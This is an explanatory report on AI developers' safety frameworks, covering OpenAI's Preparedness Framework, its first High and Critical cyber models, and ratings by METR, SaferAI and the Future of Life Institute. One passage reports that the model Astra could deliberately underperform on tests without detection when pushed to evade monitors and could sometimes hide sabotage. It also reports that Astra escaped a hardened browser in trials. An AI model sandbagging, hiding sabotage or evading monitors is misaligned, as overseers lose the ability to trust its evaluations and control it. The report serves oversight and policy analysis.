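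In May 2026, OpenAI again addressed harmful manipulation, including election interference, in a separate document published to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no levels for harmful manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

Version 2 also has a clause on competitors, similar to Anthropic's footnote 18. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI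 to tell anyone when the group does so. OpenAI could therefore lower its standard in response to competitors without invoking the clause.

### The first High models

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as its first High model in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

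In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. Safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). OpenAI answered that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do.

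OpenAI's reading is hard to reconcile with the text of its own framework. Long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk but is not a condition of the requirement beside it. OpenAI may, however, meet the requirement by showing with tests that a model can't carry out the harm autonomously. Such evidence would have been a better answer than arguing that the requirement did not apply.

### The first Critical models

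In July 2026, after a security incident, several safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had already passed the company's Critical limit. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

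By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

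Outside evidence only partly supports the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On tests of individual skills, Astra averaged 100% for simulated network attacks, up from 94% for its predecessor, and 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. OpenAI counted the browser and operating system in its own trials as hardened, so the findings may differ partly because the two companies set different standards for a hardened target. Rating Astra Critical too early would be a safer mistake than doing so too late.

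### What Critical required in 2023 and requires now

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | Exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or new attack strategies from a general goal | Exploits for such flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from a general goal |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to high | None until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |
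| Release | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| How OpenAI checks | Repeats the capability tests with safeguards on | Assesses each safeguard |

The beta was stricter about release. With its safeguards on, Astra would have had to drop two levels, to the point where it could speed up a skilled attacker but not build valuable exploits alone. That would have been hard to show, because in OpenAI's tests Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest, roughly one request in twelve. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, which the beta would have counted as a possible mitigation. The beta might therefore have allowed some kind of release,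 but OpenAI would have needed a particular test result to justify it, whereas now it needs to be satisfied that the remaining risk is small enough.

That judgment depends partly on monitoring, which has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, disclosed that the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. It could also sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall, and the company deserves credit for publishing these findings. But a model that can deliberately fail a test is a problem for either version of the framework.

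Version 2 looks stricter on development because it tells OpenAI to halt, but in practice OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the July incident and a longer hold on the largest planned run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August. Some training and testing of Astra continued under tighter controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and it appears to have released Astra without one. By settling on safeguards while Astra was waiting for release, OpenAI ran the same risk Google DeepMind took in 2024 when it left its protections undecided, though the safeguards OpenAI described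 in its August and September posts may well be good.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement, which means it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Under the beta, such a model would very likely have rated high for autonomy, and OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards brought that down to medium. The only specific safeguard version 2 lists for a High self-improvement rating is stronger security, though OpenAI also added monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting the rating but did not expect the monitoring and alignment checks to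 be enough "if it mattered most".

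## What METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute concluded

Between August and December 2024, three non-profits published systematic assessments of the companies' frameworks. METR described what the documents had in common and gave no marks. SaferAI, a French organisation that studies risk management, scored companies against principles taken from older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies from A to F. SaferAI and the Institute both ranked Anthropic first but thought it fell well short, and they disagreed about which company came last.

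### METR's common elements

When METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks. METR grouped excerpts from the three under eight headings: dangers covered, model weight security, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment or development, capability elicitation, timing of tests, accountability, and policy updates. The December 2025 edition covers twelve frameworks, separates halting deployment from halting development, and records which companies had each element.

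| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | NAVER, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for the weights | 11 | NAVER |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | NAVER, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Elicitation | 7 | Magic, NAVER, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
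| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon lacks only a condition for halting development, while Cohere has just four elements. Every company promises accountability and updates, which are easy to promise. Elicitation is the rarest element, a serious gap because test results mean little without it.

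Two companies may define the same element differently. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores, whereas most others describe abilities in words. Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only some cover self-replication, persuasion or models that deceive their developers.

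METR's count also doesn't distinguish between firm and weak commitments. METR credits version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with conditions for halting development, although the company had by then removed its passage about pausing development. Presumably METR was counting weaker wording elsewhere. METR also helped invent these frameworks, so its list partly measures how closely companies followed its own template.

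In September 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a rubric for grading frameworks. Its seven criteria broadly cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable, whether the company would stick to it, and whether outsiders could check. Graders would mark a framework from A to F on each criterion, using 21 indicators as a guide. The researchers suggested grading through surveys, audits or repeated rounds of expert judgement, but did not grade any frameworks themselves.

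### SaferAI's scores

Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported SaferAI's first ratings on 2 October. SaferAI scored six companies from 0 to 5 on how they modelled threats, planned to reduce risk, and organised red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. It did no red teaming itself. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. He hoped it would publish something on this within six months. xAI published its draft framework four months later.

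After Anthropic rewrote its policy on 15 October and removed several of the numbers in it, SaferAI cut the company's score to 1.9. This moved Anthropic from the "moderate" band to the "weak" band, which also included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

According to Chow, SaferAI's main funders were Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, so both raters share a backer with the company they rated highest. Anthropic's quick downgrade is some evidence that it got no special leniency, but the connection is still relevant to readers of either ranking.

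In July 2025 SaferAI introduced a much more detailed method. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes 65 criteria, each scored from 0% if the framework did not mention the principle to 100% if the company's measures were exemplary. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. No company was rated better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both fallen since the first ratings, though the change of method makes that comparison rough.

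That December, SaferAI's researchers published their method and the results for twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores, weighted across the 65 criteria, ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was that companies generally did not specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. In the same month, METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. Both findings can be right, since a company can promise to stop in some circumstances without specifying them.

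The case for the low scores depends partly on how well the comparison with other industries holds. SaferAI wants companies to put a number on the risk they will tolerate. An aircraft maker can design to a tolerated failure rate because it has decades of crash records, but nobody has such records for AI-assisted biological attacks. Meta gave a similar reason for leaving numbers out of its framework, and Anthropic gave one for dropping its sixfold buffer. Both companies have a point, and a made-up number could be worse than none. But without a number, a company can decide after finishing a model that whatever risk remains is tolerable. Publishing even a rough figure in advance, with the reasoning behind it, would make that harder.

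### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, published on 11 December, has a wider scope. Institute staff gathered evidence on six companies under 42 indicators, grouped into six domains. These include test results on current models, corporate governance and public lobbying as well as the frameworks. Seven panellists, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. At least four panellists graded each domain, and they could weigh the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain results.

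The table shows how the six companies did, with the two July editions for comparison.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 | Framework grade, 2024 | Framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | D- | C |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | D- | C+ |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
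| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | F | D |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | F | C- |

No framework earned more than a D+ in 2024. Under the Future of Life Institute's grading guide, a C was for a framework that would "probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk", and a D was for one that might, or for one still in preparation. Zhipu, xAI and Meta had promised at Seoul to write frameworks and had two months left to do so, so they could have qualified for a D. They averaged 0.35, an F, which suggests most of the panel gave little credit for the promise.

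The letter grades exaggerate the gap between xAI and Meta. On the American grade-point scale, which the Institute uses, a D- starts at 0.7, so xAI's 0.75 is a bare pass and Meta's 0.65 is a fail. Meta scored higher on risk assessment, current harms and governance, but it got 0 for transparency and communication, where xAI got 2.23. The panel marked Meta down because its leaders dismissed extreme risks, and it praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. Without the transparency and communication scores, Meta would have passed with an average of 0.80 and xAI would have failed with 0.45.

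Companies' responses to the Institute's survey also affected their grades. xAI and Zhipu answered the questions, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. OpenAI declined to take part. The Institute lowered the transparency grade of any company that did not engage by one step, which took about 0.05 off its overall score, or half the difference between xAI's and Meta's scores.

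### Better grades for weaker promises

In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and gave Anthropic's framework a B-. Every company in the table had a better framework grade than in 2024. But the edition also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

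The rise has a few explanations. Meta and xAI had no framework to grade in 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published fuller ones. Z.ai still has none, and its small rise came from signing safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team. The questions also changed. In 2024 the framework domain had eight indicators, including one on conditional pauses. By 2026 the Institute was using four broad indicators borrowed from SaferAI, none specifically about pausing. Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on the panel both times, but the other three of its seven members were new. Because the Institute keeps individual marks confidential, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from better frameworks and how much from different graders.

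The grading scale probably stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's website gives values only for whole letters, but the full report includes the 2024 scale with its pluses and minuses, and the letters awarded fit that scale. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The scorecard lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but the report's text lists it as a C+ in one place.

The finding about pauses is well supported for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all removed or softened their earlier wording about stopping. The case against OpenAI is weaker because the reviewer relied on a clause about safeguards, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor does. On paper, OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter than its predecessor about halting development at the Critical level, and OpenAI paused some training in the weeks after the Index came out. But the panel was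 right that several companies now make their restraint depend on their competitors', and if every company does that, one careless company can cause the rest to loosen their standards.

### Documents and conduct

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published new ratings on 17 July 2025. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but SaferAI put Meta third and Google DeepMind fourth, while the Institute put Google DeepMind third and Meta fifth, behind xAI. The headline of the Institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), was about the change in second place.

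SaferAI and the Institute disagree mostly because they chose to measure different things. SaferAI scores the written frameworks. Meta's describes in detail how an attack might unfold, which earns marks under SaferAI's criteria however Meta behaves. Google DeepMind, in Campos's view, did good safety research but made few solid commitments. The Institute gives credit for research and for how models perform on safety benchmarks, which helps Google DeepMind and hurts Meta, whose leaders had been dismissive of extreme risks. SaferAI's scores are more useful for judging a company's written policy. The Institute's overall grade is closer to a judgement of the whole company, so it is a poor guide to the framework alone.

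Agreement between SaferAI's and the Institute's rankings is weaker evidence than it seems. By 2026 the Institute was using SaferAI's indicators and its evidence on frameworks, though the panel still chose the grades. If SaferAI misread a policy, the mistake could appear in both rankings.

The Institute's evidence on company conduct includes findings that the frameworks alone would not reveal. The 2026 edition reports that no company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, on the flagship models under review. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" by its staff. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

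But most of this evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Security mitigations are about half of what a framework is for, so a safety grade without this information is substantially incomplete.

The Institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Index's 37 indicators now include whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the Institute's survey. Some panellists also have strong public positions. Revanur, for example,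 runs Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation.

None of this makes the grades wrong. The panellists choose the marks, and the Institute publishes the evidence so that readers can disagree. But the 2024 panel marked Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind down for lobbying against SB 1047, and someone who thought it a bad law would have no reason to do that. The framework grades are less open to this problem than the overall grades, so it would be sensible to rely on them more.

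The companies have said little in public about their ratings. Google DeepMind told The Guardian in July 2025 that the two new reports did not take all of its safety work into account. That is a fair criticism of SaferAI, which scores only what is in a framework, but less so of the Institute, which invites companies to supply missing information through its survey. More companies now answer the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai all did so for the 2026 edition, though xAI, which had answered in 2024, did not.

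### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR tried to check a company's account of itself against internal data, which neither SaferAI nor the Institute could do. METR had access to Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

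In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. This criticism is more damaging than a low mark for vague thresholds. A rater who only reads policies would credit Anthropic for promising to publish risk reports, but could not tell that one of them was inaccurate.

Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The two findings measure different things, because METR looked at a narrower set of tasks than the overall capabilities in Anthropic's threshold and used a later baseline.

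Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to double the speed of AI research would be valuable to any competitor. But because of the redactions, outsiders can't rework METR's estimate as they can the Institute's averages, and have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they will probably never see.
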